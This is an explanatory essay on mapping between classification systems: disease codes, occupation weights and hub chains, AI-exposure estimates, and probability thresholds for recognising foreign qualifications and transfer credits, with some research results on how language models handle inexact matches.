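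- a definition based on published studies from other countries
- a forward map, which looked up each old code in the old-to-new GEM file
- a forward-backward map, which added every new code that the new-to-old file linked to one of the ten old codes

| Codes used | Number of codes | Strokes found | Strokes per 1,000 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old codes, January–March 2015 | 10 | 11,011 | 0.191 |
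| Published definition, January–March 2016 | 119 | 11,058 | 0.193 |
| Forward map, January–March 2016 | 12 | 791 | 0.014 |
| Forward-backward map, January–March 2016 | 91 | 10,898 | 0.190 |

The forward map found 93% fewer strokes than the published definition, in practically the same 57 million people. The old-to-new file has an entry for every old code but doesn't include every new code, so the forward map missed "cerebral infarction, unspecified", the most common of the new stroke codes. Searching the new-to-old file, which has an entry for every new code, recovered it. That code made up only 24 to 38% of the stroke codes that insurers submitted, so the forward map must have missed other common codes too.

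Someone checking the forward map row by row could find each link plausible. But if safety monitors had relied on the map, they would have found it much harder to notice a drug that caused strokes, and the people taking it would have been harmed as a result.

The effect varied by disease. For heart attacks, all three methods found between 16,391 and 16,781 cases, because each included the most common codes. The rate of angioedema, a swelling under the skin, fell from 0.338 to about 0.26 per 1,000 members whichever definition the researchers used, and they couldn't explain why. A sudden change in a rate is therefore a reason to check the map, but it doesn't prove that the map caused the change. *Early impact of the ICD-10-CM transition on selected health outcomes* (2018), a follow-up covering about 172 million people, found steady rates for heart attacks and high blood pressure. For stroke,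 angioedema and diabetes, at least some of the definitions gave inconsistent trends.

Other jumps came from decisions about which codes to count as a disease. Mainor, Morden and colleagues (2018), in *ICD-10 Coding Will Challenge Researchers*, found that asthma in older Americans' hospital stays jumped 20% at the time of the switch. The jump disappeared when they removed three codes that fitted another lung disease better. *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems* reports that 16% of the categories in two American grouping systems rose or fell sharply, largely because people had decided differently which codes to include. One such decision was whether a breech presentation, in which the baby is not head-first, counts as a complication of pregnancy.

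### Gender incongruence

Sometimes the target system has a category for the same people but describes them in a way the source system has rejected. On 25 May 2019, WHO approved the removal of "gender identity disorder" from ICD-11 (UN News, 2019). A new category, gender incongruence, went into a new chapter on sexual health. WHO/Europe's *transgender health in the context of ICD-11* says the change reflects evidence that trans and gender-diverse identities are not mental ill health, and that classifying them as mental ill health can cause enormous stigma. WHO kept a category in the ICD so that people could still get gender-affirming care and have their insurance pay for it.

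ICD-10 has no category for gender incongruence outside its chapter on mental disorders. AutoICD API, a commercial code-lookup service, lists two ICD-10 counterparts for the ICD-11 category "gender incongruence in adolescents and adults": F64.0, "transsexualism", and F64.9, "gender identity disorder, unspecified". *F64.0*, an online copy of the entry in the American version of ICD-10, also includes "gender incongruence in adolescents and adults" among the terms that the code covers. Mapping back to F64 therefore puts the patient's diagnosis back in the chapter from which WHO removed it.

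Whether ICD-11's "gender incongruence of adolescence or adulthood" is a good match for ICD-10's F64.0, "transsexualism", depends on the criterion for equivalence. If the criterion is which patients the category covers and what care they seek, the two are close, though WHO redefined the category as well as renaming it. If the criterion includes what the code implies about the patient, ICD-10 has no counterpart, because every code under F64 implies a mental disorder.

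The main argument for keeping the link is that people need a code to get care, insurance coverage and legal recognition. RFSL, a Swedish organisation for LGBTQ people, explains that access to care in Sweden requires a diagnosis of gender dysphoria, the distress that a mismatch between gender identity and assigned sex can cause. Iranti, a South African advocacy group, lists legal gender recognition and healthcare coverage among the uses of ICD codes. If a patient whose records use ICD-11 moves to a country where insurers accept only ICD-10 codes, and the crosswalk gives no match, the claim has no diagnosis and the insurer can refuse to pay for hormones or surgery. The patient may have to wait for a new assessment, and treatment may stop in the meantime. Recording "no match" could also make it look in national figures as if nobody needed such care, which would be a poor basis for funding clinics.

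The argument against the link is that it classifies the patient as having a mental disorder, which WHO has concluded is false. That classification stays in the record, where employers, courts or other doctors may see it. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, reported that insurers sometimes question mental health claims more rigorously than claims for physical illness, so F64 may allow a patient's claim to be considered but make it harder to get approved. The link also adds people to the statistical total for mental disorders even though ICD-11 doesn't classify them that way.

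The trans advocacy group GATE (2018) welcomed the move out of the mental health chapter but objected to WHO's argument about reducing stigma. It said that this argument makes the stigma attached to mental illness seem natural and ignores trans people who do have mental disorders. A mapper who accepts GATE's objection can still oppose the link to F64 as inaccurate.

Much of the conflict comes from using one table for every purpose. For an insurance claim, keeping the link seems better if the patient would otherwise lose treatment, which is usually a more immediate harm than an outdated label. A statistician counting mental disorders can leave these patients out of the total and report them on a separate line. Neither solution is complete. The insurer may receive only "F64.0", while the note that the match is approximate stays in the hospital's mapping table. The patient has the most to lose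 either way, so the hospital could also ask the patient before sending the code.

Mapping in the other direction raises a milder version of the problem. Converting old F64 records to ICD-11 removes the implication of mental disorder, which many patients would presumably welcome. But a historian studying how psychiatry treated these patients would need the original codes, because the converted records would make it seem that doctors had never classified them as mentally ill.

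### How models handle broader and narrower links

Computer scientists study similar problems under the name "ontology matching". An ontology is a formal description of categories and the relations between them, such as which categories are subtypes of others. For years, researchers have compared matching programs on shared benchmarks, many of which test only whether the programs find exact equivalents.

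In 2024, Macilenti and colleagues found that a method of prompting GPT-4 that had worked on those benchmarks lost most of its accuracy on a larger, unpublished set of links, and failed when one category was broader or narrower than the other, according to the summary in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (Vernie and Grabmair, 2026). Macilenti and colleagues attributed the poor results to the larger number of candidates and the broader and narrower links.

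Broader links were still hard for the models in an experiment by Song, Chen and colleagues (*AgentMap*, 2026). They took four pairs of ontologies, three medical and one about food, with known exact matches. For some source categories, they deleted the exact match from the target, so the right answer became the category directly above the deleted one. GPT-4.1-mini had to decide whether each source category had an exact match and, if not, find the nearest broader category.

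Song and colleagues first gave the model the five candidates with the most similar embeddings. In another test, they added the categories just above and below those candidates and told the model to reason step by step. Their own system, AgentMap, checks the candidates for an exact match, then for a broader one, and searches up to two levels higher in the ontology if it finds none.

| Subject | Exact matches found, five candidates | Nearest broader category found, five candidates | Nearest broader, with neighbours and reasoning | Nearest broader, AgentMap |
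|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body parts | 94% | 13% | 32% | 35% |
| Drugs | 98% | 3% | 29% | 38% |
| Diseases | 94% | 36% | 48% | 51% |
| Food | 71% | 9% | 16% | 17% |

The search partly explains the very low scores with five candidates, because it may often have left the right answer off the list. When Song and colleagues stopped AgentMap from moving up the ontology, its score on broader categories for body parts fell from 35% to 15%. But even with the neighbouring categories on the list, the model usually missed the nearest broader one.

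When a category has no exact counterpart, a broader category can be a better match than a similar specific one. Suppose the target system lacks "viral meningitis" but has "bacterial meningitis" and "meningitis". Choosing "bacterial meningitis" because the names look alike would record the wrong disease for the patient, whereas "meningitis" is correct but less specific.

The scoring also accepted only the category directly above the deleted one, so an answer two levels up counted as wrong even though it was true but less detailed. The scores therefore don't show how many patients would get a false diagnosis. GPT-4.1-mini is a small model by current standards. Song and colleagues also tried AgentMap with four open models, none of which did much better, but didn't test the strongest models of 2026.

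### Whether models decline when nothing fits

Every source category in Song and colleagues' experiment had a right answer in the target. If AgentMap finds no broader category after climbing two levels, its last prompt requires the model to pick one anyway and doesn't allow it to answer "none". That makes sense in a test where an answer always exists. If someone used the same prompt to map underdosing to the old American codes, the model would have to choose a code, and it might choose poisoning by the same drug, which is nearly the opposite problem.

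De Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors*, gave 33 models 437 short clinical phrases in Brazilian Portuguese, along with search results from a classification for primary care. The prompt told the models to choose the best code, or to return an empty answer if no result was good enough. Most models rarely invented codes, but they had trouble returning an empty answer when the search had found nothing suitable, which the researchers call overconfidence.

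A forced match is harder to catch than an invented code, because a real code that doesn't fit still passes a software check that the code exists. Overall scores can also hide forced matches. Always taking the first search result scored 80 out of 100 on F1, while 28 of the 33 models scored higher and the best reached 87. Most of the phrases had a suitable code among the search results, so a model could do well while almost never declining to assign a code.

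The models in that test date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may decline more readily. An organisation can check its own model by adapting Song and colleagues' method. Staff would choose a category in the target system and decide which broader categories they would accept as substitutes, which would differ between a research table and an insurance claim. They would then delete the category and those substitutes, and count how often the model still returned a code.

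## Dividing one category among several

Statisticians often have no individual records when they divide a total, such as the number of people under an old occupation code, among several new codes. They use mapping weights, which are the shares of the total that go to each new code.

### A table of weights

A crosswalk with weights has three columns: source, target and weight. To find the count in target category j, a program adds up what each source category contributes:

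y(j) = w(1,j) × x(1) + w(2,j) × x(2) + … + w(n,j) × x(n)

Here x(i) is the number of people in source category i, and w(i,j) is the share of them assigned to target category j. The weights of each source category must add up to 1. Huang, who calls a table of these weights a "crossmap", proves that this rule keeps the total number of people the same.

A conversion can preserve the total and still give the wrong count for each category. *Advances in Ex-Post Harmonisation using Graph Representations of Cross-Taxonomy Transformations* (Huang and Puzzello, 2023) gives an example with made-up counts for 2,000 Australians, of whom 1,500 are chief executives or corporate general managers. The official Australian table links both jobs to the same three international categories but doesn't specify what share belongs in each. With equal weights, the 1,500 become 500 managing directors, 500 senior government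 officials and 500 senior officials of special-interest organisations. The total is still 2,000, but Australia presumably has fewer senior government officials than managing directors.

The weights also work in only one direction. In the same example, 300 local government legislators, 150 members of parliament and 10 other legislators all go into one international category with a weight of 1. Reversing those rows and keeping the weights would put all 460 people in each of the three Australian categories, for a total of 1,380 legislators. Converting back requires new weights, which can't be worked out from the total of 460.

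Huang treats the converted figures as an estimate of what a survey would have found if it had used the target list from the start. The larger the share of people in divided categories, the more of that estimate is guesswork. In the Australian example, the share is three-quarters. If most of the people had been senior defence officers, a category with a single counterpart, the choice of weights would hardly have mattered. A publisher could report the percentage of people in divided categories next to the converted figures.

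### Whose pattern counts as normal

The simplest method gives each of k target categories a weight of 1/k. It needs no data and looks neutral, but the shares depend on the target list's level of detail rather than on where people work. Suppose a source occupation has two counterparts, each with a weight of one half. If the next edition of the target list divides one of them in two, the other's weight drops to one third, even if nobody has changed jobs.

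Shares from employment data treat the workers of a particular place and time as normal. Beckhusen (2020), in *Recent Changes in the Census Industry and Occupation Classification Systems*, explains how the US Census Bureau calculates such shares, which it calls conversion rates. When the bureau adopted a new occupation list in 2018, it went back to survey answers from 2014 to 2017 that already had old codes. Software and clerks gave about 2 million of these cases a second code from the new list. The conversion rate is the proportion of cases with a given old code that received a given new one. The old category "psychologists", for example, became three:

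| New category | All psychologists | Women with an advanced degree | Men with an advanced degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical and counselling psychologists | 15.9% | 15.4% | 17.1% |
| School psychologists | 20.5% | 23.5% | 14.0% |
| Other psychologists | 63.6% | 61.0% | 68.9% |

Applying the overall rate to 1,000 male psychologists with an advanced degree would classify 205 as school psychologists, while the rate for that group would give 140. Beckhusen recommends using rates by sex and education wherever the data allow, but rates for smaller groups are based on fewer cases. The table puts 100% of psychologists with no more than a high school education in "other", which may reflect only a handful of people. The bureau's rates are also national, so applying them to one state assumes that its psychologists are divided in the same proportions as the whole country's.

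The conversion rates may not fit other years either. Applying the overall rates to the 113,284 psychologists who worked full-time all year in 2010 gives 23,212 school psychologists, while the 2018 survey counted 29,534. Some of that 27% rise may be real, and some may come from applying shares from 2014 to 2017 to 2010. The bureau's method also multiplies the margin of error by the rate, which treats the rate as exact.

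An earlier change of codes gives an idea of how far off such estimates can be. Laughlin's *From a 6-Digit to a 4-Digit Code* divides the 1,933,000 registered nurses in the bureau's 2009 table among the categories introduced in 2010. The rates give about 15,464 nurse anaesthetists and 3,866 nurse midwives. The 2010 survey counted 20,060 anaesthetists and 2,413 midwives. The estimate for midwives was 60% above the later count, though sampling error and real changes during the year could explain part of the gap. An official guide, *Occupational and industry classification systems used in the Current Population Survey*, warns that figures converted this way show general trends and are unlikely to support precise comparisons between two dates.

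Statisticians who have individual records can avoid fixed shares. *Statistical Classifications* (Aloulou, Gillman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 1960 census category, "lawyer or judge". A statistical model can use each person's age, income, employer and location to predict whether they were a lawyer or a judge. This uses more of the evidence than a single percentage, but it treats the typical judge as the standard, so it would probably classify a young judge on a low salary as a lawyer.

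### How weights can decide who gets help

Suppose a country has 1,000 workers under one occupation code and runs a retraining programme for jobs that AI is likely to change. The programme accepts a group of workers if the group's average AI exposure is at least 0.5, where exposure is a score from 0 to 1 for how much of the work AI could speed up. Exposure scores exist only for a foreign list, where the country's code corresponds to two occupations, A (score 0.6) and B (score 0.2).

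With equal shares, the average is (500 × 0.6 + 500 × 0.2) / 1,000 = 0.40, and the programme turns the workers away. If a survey then shows that 800 do job A and 200 do job B, the average becomes (800 × 0.6 + 200 × 0.2) / 1,000 = 0.52, and the programme accepts them. The programme accepts the workers once the share in job A reaches 75%.

The survey might also show that 90% of the 600 women do job A, but only 65% of the 400 men.

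| Shares used | Share in A | Average exposure | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 0.40 | No |
| All workers | 80% | 0.52 | Yes |
| Women only | 90% | 0.56 | Yes |
| Men only | 65% | 0.46 | No |

If the programme assesses everyone together, it gives places to 200 people in job B, whose work AI will hardly affect. If it assesses women and men separately, it rejects 260 men who do job A. Both results come from correct data. The mapper has to decide whom to assess together, and more facts about the workers' jobs wouldn't settle that as long as the programme judges people in groups.

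In principle, the shares are a matter of fact. Someone who knew what each of the 1,000 workers did could count them and wouldn't need weights. When nobody knows, choosing between equal shares and another country's shares involves a value judgment of the kind Rudner described, because each choice risks a different error. An agency that thought missing exposed workers was worse than wasting retraining places could reasonably accept the group without a survey. It could also ask the workers what they do, which may cost less than retraining the wrong people.

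### Chains through a hub

A hub system is a third classification that links two others. Linking 20 national occupation lists directly would take 190 crosswalks, one for each pair, while linking each list to a shared hub takes only 20.

To get from source category i to target category j, a program multiplies the weight from i to each hub category h by the weight from h to j, and adds the results:

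w(i,j) = u(i,1) × v(1,j) + u(i,2) × v(2,j) + … + u(i,m) × v(m,j)

This is the rule for multiplying two matrices, or tables of numbers. Huang's example is the United Nations classification of industries. Official tables link revision 4 to revision 3.1 and revision 3.1 to revision 2, but none links revision 4 to revision 2. Multiplying the two tables gives the missing one, which shows directly which of the original categories went into each final one.

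A distinction that the hub lacks can't be recovered at the other end. Suppose a source country and a target country both list nurses and midwives separately, but the hub has only "nursing staff". Both source categories go into the hub with a weight of 1, and the hub category then splits equally:

| Source category | Weight to "nurse" | Weight to "midwife" |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 |
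| Midwife | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 |

If the source country has 900 nurses and 100 midwives, the result is 500 of each, although the two lists have the same categories. A health ministry that relied on this figure might stop training midwives. Dividing the hub category 90/10 would make the totals right, but only because 90 nurses would be counted as midwives and 90 midwives as nurses. With the same weights, a second country with 700 nurses and 300 midwives would also appear to have 900 and 100. No other weights would help, because nurses would still be divided in the same proportions as midwives.

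The crosswalk on R-bloggers chains several tables together, going from American occupation codes to international ones, then to Australia's newest list, and then to the older list Australia shares with New Zealand. The first table uses detailed European occupations, but the Australian tables link only to broader international groups, so the program has to discard the European detail. It then keeps a link between an American occupation and an Australian group only if at least half of the detailed occupations in that group support it. Because the program counts occupations rather than workers, it can remove the link that suits most workers. If one occupation employs nine-tenths of the people in a group of four occupations, the link that suits them has only 25% support and is removed.

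The blogger built the table in an afternoon for a later post and acknowledges its weaknesses. The table retains most American occupations, but some categories may have lost more than others, and some occupations may be in the wrong group. The blogger concludes that comparing job titles or descriptions directly, as the European Commission did, would be easier to justify.

### American tasks for the world's jobs

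Analysts often use the American O*NET database as a hub because few countries have anything like it. Release 30.2 has 18,796 task statements for 923 occupations, with survey ratings of how important and how frequent each task is. The Dais, a Canadian policy institute, says Canada's own occupation database offered no common way to compare the skills and knowledge that different jobs require. Once researchers have linked Canadian codes to O*NET, they can use its ratings. American data may be good enough for a rough comparison of occupations.

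*The Delegation Divide*, which estimates how much work AI agents could take over in 146 countries, acknowledges that its crosswalk has the drawback of applying the American mix of tasks unchanged to every country. It cites earlier research in which an O*NET-based measure overstated how much people in poorer countries could work from home, because they use fewer digital tools in the same occupations. Also, only 193 of the task statements belong mainly to skilled agricultural, forestry and fishery work, even though this work employs a large share of workers in low-income countries.

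*The Delegation Divide* had two Claude models rate every O*NET task and then moved the ratings to ISCO-08, the international occupation list, in three steps:

1. An official table links the 2019 version of the O*NET codes to the 2010 version. Ninety-seven of the newer codes descend from several older ones and divide their weight equally among them.
2. Removing the last two digits turns the 2010 O*NET codes into codes of the general American occupation list, SOC 2010.
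3. A table from a Polish research institute links SOC 2010 to ISCO-08. Of its 839 American codes, 683 go to one international group, 102 to two, 30 to three and 24 to four or more. Each of k groups gets a weight of 1/k, and one code has 17 groups, so each gets about 6%.

These weights determine how much the tasks of each American occupation count in the profile of an international group, not how workers are divided among groups. Because the formula leaves out American employment, a rare occupation counts as much as a common one if each has the same number of international counterparts.

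The chain also had gaps. The institute's table lacked two American codes, one of them for surgical technologists. For each, the researchers used an "all other" code in the same broad group or, if there was none, the lowest-numbered code available. This put surgical technologists with "health associate professionals not elsewhere classified", which the paper's appendix calls an approximation. Four new computing jobs, including penetration testers and blockchain engineers, had no 2010 code, so the researchers assigned them by hand to "computer occupations, all other". Seven international groups, among them pawnbrokers and street sweepers, received no tasks of their own and inherited those of the wider group.

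A coarse link can lose much of the detail that distinguishes occupations. An earlier crosswalk by one of the two researchers matched American and Colombian occupations only by the first digit of their codes. As a result, 440 Colombian occupations shared just nine sets of tasks, and surgeons had the same set as statisticians.

### How much the weights changed the results

*The Delegation Divide* estimates that AI agents could take over at least part of 35.2% of the world's working time, measured task by task. The share is 22.5% in low-income countries and 48.7% in high-income ones.

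Most countries publish employment only for broad groups of occupations, so the researchers had to borrow each occupation's share of its group from another country. They used American shares for high-income countries and Colombian shares for all others, then tested alternatives. The last column of this table shows how many percentage points the result rises when a country's income per person is 2.7 times as high.

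| Data used | World result | Rise with income |
|---|---|---|
| American and Colombian shares | 35.2% | 7.23 |
| Equal shares within each group | 34.9% | 7.43 |
| Colombian shares for every country | 35.6% | 7.66 |
| European skill lists instead of American tasks | 38.0% | 4.66 |

Changing the shares had little effect on either figure. Replacing the American task statements with ESCO's skill lists cut the gap between rich and poor countries by about a third, so the content of the hub may matter more than the shares. The comparison is imperfect because ESCO's lists contain skills rather than tasks and only one of the two models rated them. The choice of model had an even larger effect on the world figure, which was 35.3% with Claude Sonnet's ratings alone and 51.4% with Claude Haiku's.

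These tests vary the employment shares but not the 1/k weights in the crosswalk. Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues tested 1/k weights in *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026). Their main measure of AI exposure covers 141 countries and relies on Polish task data, which avoids the American hub but applies Polish job descriptions to every country. To check it against a measure based on O*NET, they built a crosswalk and took plain averages at each step. The correlation between the two measures across broad occupation groups was 0.954 with plain averages and 0.957 with 1/k weights.

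*AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors* (2026) had to assign occupations to industries. Three versions of its crosswalk changed the main estimate by at most about 3.4%, and none changed whether a sector's energy use rose or fell. One version moved shelf stockers, vehicle cleaners and refuse collectors. The study also compared assigning each ambiguous occupation to one sector with splitting it between two, using shares that experts had justified.

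These results are reassuring for world averages and broad rankings, where errors in different occupations can cancel out, but less so for someone whose occupation scores near a cut-off. In the retraining example, a change of 0.12 in one occupation's score decided whether 1,000 people got help, and a change that size could easily go unnoticed in a world average. Murugan and colleagues found that their measures differed mainly for a few occupations, such as computing professionals and assemblers, so people in those jobs have the most reason to ask which crosswalk an agency used.

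### Choices buried in data-cleaning scripts

*The Delegation Divide* lists its repairs in an appendix. Huang finds that researchers often describe such work only in general terms and leave the details in the scripts that clean their data. One script that Huang examines sorts occupation codes into 12 groups. One line labels codes between 2400 and 2500 as teachers, and a later line labels codes between 2000 and 3000 as professionals unless they are already labeled as teachers. A reader has to combine the two lines to learn which codes count as professionals. Huang recovers the whole crosswalk by running the script on a test table that isolates each code, then recording the group each code is assigned to. One group contains 87 codes and another contains only one.

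Huang and Puzzello's example is a program of more than 800 lines, by the economists Justin Pierce and Peter Schott, which links traded products to industries. If a product has no industry code, the program looks at the products numbered just before and after it, and if both belong to the same industry, it assigns the product to that industry. A research assistant matched the remaining products by hand, and one line of the program corrects a typo in the assistant's file. Huang and Puzzello put the weights in a separate table, so their conversion needs only three lines of code. Somebody still has to choose the weights, but other people can read them without reading the program, or swap in a different table to see what changes.

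AI systems now write many of these scripts. Claude wrote most of the script for the R-bloggers crosswalk, which drops any occupation code that has no counterpart in the next table. The blogger published the script and had it count how many occupations remained. Huang recommends confirming before the conversion that the table of weights covers every source category in the data.

The Census Bureau offers a documented alternative, publishing its conversion rates, the method behind them and a spreadsheet for applying them. A footnote in Beckhusen's report discloses that the bureau excluded people previously coded as psychologists from the calculation if the software gave them a new code outside the three expected ones. Anyone who reads the footnote can take that omission into account.

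If the original survey answers survive, a language model could do the same double coding much more cheaply than clerks, and a statistical office could publish separate shares for every group large enough to measure. Double coding is impossible when only totals survive, but a model will still supply a weight if asked. A weight of 0.8 on its own doesn't show whether it came from data on American workers, data on Colombian workers or a guess.

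## How sure a model must be before it calls two qualifications equivalent

An official who is asked to recognise a nurse's foreign diploma has to accept or refuse it, usually without being certain that it is equivalent to the local one. The official can't split a single diploma between two categories, as a statistician can split 1,000 workers. A model can estimate the probability that the diplomas are equivalent, but someone still has to choose a threshold, the lowest probability at which the official will accept. As Rudner argued, that choice depends on how bad each mistake would be.

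### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that two qualifications are equivalent. Accepting is a mistake if they are not, which has a probability of 1 − p. Refusing is a mistake if they are, which has a probability of p. Suppose that correct decisions cost nothing, and that C(wrong acceptance) and C(wrong refusal) measure the harm of each mistake on the same scale. On average, the two decisions then cost:

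- accepting: (1 − p) × C(wrong acceptance)
- refusing: p × C(wrong refusal)

Accepting is better when its average cost is lower, which happens when:

p > C(wrong acceptance) / (C(wrong acceptance) + C(wrong refusal))

Suppose a model puts the probability that two qualifications are equivalent at 0.6. If a wrong acceptance is four times as bad as a wrong refusal, the threshold is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8, and the official should refuse. If the ratio is reversed, the threshold falls to 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2, and the official should accept the same diploma on the same evidence. Officials can set the threshold by deciding how many wrong refusals they would tolerate to prevent one wrong acceptance. They don't have to measure how bad a lost career is, because only the ratio of the two harms matters.

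Officials can also look for more evidence. Suppose a wrong acceptance counts as a loss of 4, a wrong refusal as a loss of 1, and writing to the foreign university, which would settle the question, as a loss of 0.2. If p, the probability that the qualifications are equivalent, is 0.6, the expected loss is 0.6 from refusing and 1.6 from accepting, so writing is the best choice. It remains the best choice whenever p is between 0.2 and 0.95.

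The formula needs a reliable p, meaning that about 60% of the diplomas a model scores at 0.6 should be equivalent. It also requires that harm to the nurse can be weighed against harm to patients. Someone who thinks no number of saved careers can justify an avoidable death would reject any fixed ratio and might set a minimum level of certainty instead.

### The costs hidden in a similarity cut-off

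Many matching programs give each pair of descriptions a similarity score and accept the pair if the score is above a cut-off, such as 0.8. A score of 0.8 doesn't mean an 80% chance that the two qualifications are equivalent. To estimate that chance, someone would have to check how many pairs are equivalent in a sample that scored about 0.8.

If 60% of the pairs scoring at the 0.8 cut-off are equivalent, that cut-off suits someone who thinks a wrong acceptance is 1.5 times as bad as a wrong refusal. If only 20% are equivalent, it suits someone who thinks a wrong refusal is four times as bad as a wrong acceptance. The programmer who chose 0.8 may have had neither view in mind. Even when a program calculates a reliable probability of equivalence, accepting every pair above 0.5 involves a hidden choice, because it treats the two mistakes as equally bad.

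### Who has to prove the difference

The Council of Europe's *Convention on the recognition of qualifications concerning higher education* (1997), drawn up with UNESCO and usually called the Lisbon Recognition Convention, explicitly gives applicants the benefit of the doubt. A member country must recognise a degree from another member country unless the body assessing the application can show a "substantial difference" between that degree and the corresponding domestic one. If the body refuses, it must give its reasons and explain what the applicant could do to obtain recognition later, and the applicant can appeal. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on the Recognition of Qualifications* (1997) adds that a decision in the applicant's favour needs no justification.

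*The European Recognition Manual for Higher Education Institutions* (2025), coordinated by Nuffic, the Dutch organisation for international education, in effect sets a low threshold for recognising a qualification. It defines a substantial difference as one that would most likely prevent the applicant from succeeding in their intended studies. It also says that uncertainty about parts of a qualification is not enough to refuse it. If "most likely" means "more likely than not", an admissions officer who gives an applicant a 60% chance of being well enough prepared has to recognise the degree. Officers may also recognise a degree despite a substantial difference.

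The Convention doesn't list which differences are substantial, and countries disagree about them. *Substantial Differences*, by the Thematic Peer Group on the implementation of the Lisbon Recognition Convention, reports a 2016 survey with 50 answers from member countries. Forty-nine respondents said a lack of accreditation could be a substantial difference. Thirty-five said the same of a programme more than a year shorter than their own, 21 of a missing final thesis and six of part-time study. A model trained on one country's decisions would therefore learn that country's view of which differences are substantial.

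Applicants still have to provide truthful information about their qualifications. The Council of Europe's explanatory report also lets a country withhold recognition if the applicant's home country supplies no information about the institution. The report acknowledges that this may disadvantage students of serious private colleges.

The duty to give reasons also limits how an office can use a model. A high score might help an officer approve a clear case quickly, but a similarity score of 0.43 would hardly count as a reason for refusal. The officer would have to explain what the applicant's education lacks and why that matters for the intended studies.

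Some systems put the burden of proof on the applicant. Nuffic describes an older approach, called equivalence or nostrification, in which every part of a foreign programme had to match a part of the local one. It was common from the 1950s to the mid-1970s and still exists in some countries. If a programme has 30 courses and each has an independent 95% chance of matching, the chance that all 30 match is 21%. Nuffic considers this approach outdated and an obstacle to fair recognition. It gives the example of a history graduate applying for a master's degree abroad, who has studied a different country's history but can learn the rest. Checking each component is easier to justify when a missing one could be dangerous, as in a surgeon's training.

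The Convention doesn't cover access to regulated professions, those that people may practise only if they meet legal requirements. The authorities that control access to them can also require supervised practice or language skills. Patients usually can't judge a nurse's training for themselves, and some nursing mistakes are irreversible, which supports a high threshold for equivalence. But if a hospital is short of nurses, turning away a competent one can harm patients too, so even an authority that cared only about patients would have to consider the harm done by wrong refusals.

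### Study, work or a licence

The purpose of recognition determines what has to match, which changes p, and how much harm each mistake would do, which changes the threshold. In one of Nuffic's examples, an admissions officer accepts a vocational computing qualification for entry to a bachelor's degree in computer science but would report a substantial difference if the same person applied to study medicine. In another, an engineer applies for a doctorate, and the university should check only whether their existing degree prepares students for research, not whether it qualifies them to practise.

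The next table applies this to a single foreign nursing diploma, with invented numbers.

| Purpose | What has to match | p | Cost of wrong acceptance to wrong refusal | Threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Master's degree in public health | Preparation for the course | 0.85 | 1 to 2 | 0.33 | Accept |
| Office job at a health charity | General level of education | 0.90 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 | Accept |
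| Licence to work as a nurse | Training in every area the law requires | 0.60 | 4 to 1 | 0.80 | Refuse for now |

If a crosswalk had only one row for this diploma, the university, the charity and the licensing authority would all get the same answer. Nuffic recommends that officers state the purpose in each decision and make a new assessment if the applicant later needs recognition for another purpose.

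Institutions also have options between refusal and full acceptance. Nuffic suggests that a university could admit a physics graduate to a master's degree in mathematics on condition that they make up the missing courses. A licensing authority could similarly let the nurse work under supervision while she completes a missing placement. This would harm her less than a refusal and protect patients better than a full licence.

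### Matching courses in New York

Universities make similar decisions when transfer students ask for credit for courses they have already taken. Kwak, Adelkar and Pardos (2026), in *Advancing credit mobility through stakeholder-informed AI design and adoption*, cite a US government finding that students lose an average of 43% of their credits when they transfer. They tested AI course matching with the State University of New York (SUNY), where 52 of the 64 institutions supplied complete data. The data covered 120,749 courses and 156,968 pairs that SUNY already treated as equivalent.

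The researchers first showed each of 41 transfer-credit staff ten courses from a Californian community college, with seven possible matches per course from the University of California, Berkeley. Nineteen SUNY faculty members did the same exercise with eight courses and possible matches from their own institutions. Participants could choose one match or none. Staff chose a match in 63% of cases and faculty in 59%.

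The suggestions came from SBERT, an older embedding model, and participants complained that it matched words instead of content. For example, it had paired "Topics in Algebra" with "Elements of Algebra", although the two courses could be entirely different. One participant pointed out that campuses use the same jargon differently and wrote, "I would not trust the AI's percentage of confidence in its suggestions". If that participant is right, a better threshold won't help much, because the confidence scores are unreliable.

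Kwak and colleagues then built a method to correct for differences in how colleges describe their courses. For each college, a program learns a transformation of the embeddings, similar to a rotation, that brings courses SUNY already treats as equivalent close together. At one campus, 11 internship courses from different departments had clustered together because their titles shared the word "internship". After the adjustment, each moved closer to other courses in its own subject.

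The researchers tested the method on existing agreements they had kept out of the training data.

| Method | Correct match ranked first | Correct match in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Best method from earlier research | 13.9% | 35.6% |
| SBERT, used in the surveys | 41.3% | 71.3% |
| Best new method | 76.4% | 92.8% |

Kwak and colleagues emphasise that the new method is 5.5 times as accurate as the earlier one. But it is a little less than twice as accurate as the model that staff and faculty had judged.

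Every course in this test had a known match, but many real courses have none, so the researchers needed a minimum similarity score for accepting a match. They compared the agreed pairs, which had an average similarity of 0.869, with random pairs of courses at a similar level that had no agreement, which averaged 0.321. They chose 0.547, which they describe as balancing a high rate of correct acceptances against a low rate of wrong ones.

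That calculation doesn't include the harm from either mistake, but it implies how bad one is relative to the other. Suppose "balancing" means giving equal weight to the percentage of equivalent pairs the program misses and the percentage of non-equivalent pairs it accepts. If 10 of every 100 candidate pairs are equivalent, missing 10% of them is one wrong refusal, and accepting 10% of the other 90 is nine wrong acceptances. Giving these equal weight treats one wrong refusal as nine times as bad as one wrong acceptance.

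That ratio may be reasonable for a list that staff will check, since rejecting a bad suggestion takes little time. It would be harder to defend if the program granted credit automatically, because a wrong match could put a student into an advanced course unprepared. The random pairs were also an easy comparison, since many presumably came from unrelated subjects, and a cut-off that separates algebra from art history may not separate two different algebra courses.

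The program found 2,787,526 further pairs above the cut-off. Kwak and colleagues multiplied this by 61%, the average rate at which staff and faculty had chosen a match, and projected about 1.7 million new agreements. But staff and faculty saw seven suggestions in each case and chose one in 61% of cases, so they approved only about 9% of the courses they saw. Staff might approve far more than 9% of the new method's top suggestions, but the surveys didn't test those. The researchers consider their projection conservative because the new method is more accurate, though they acknowledge that people might be stricter when a real student's credits are at stake.

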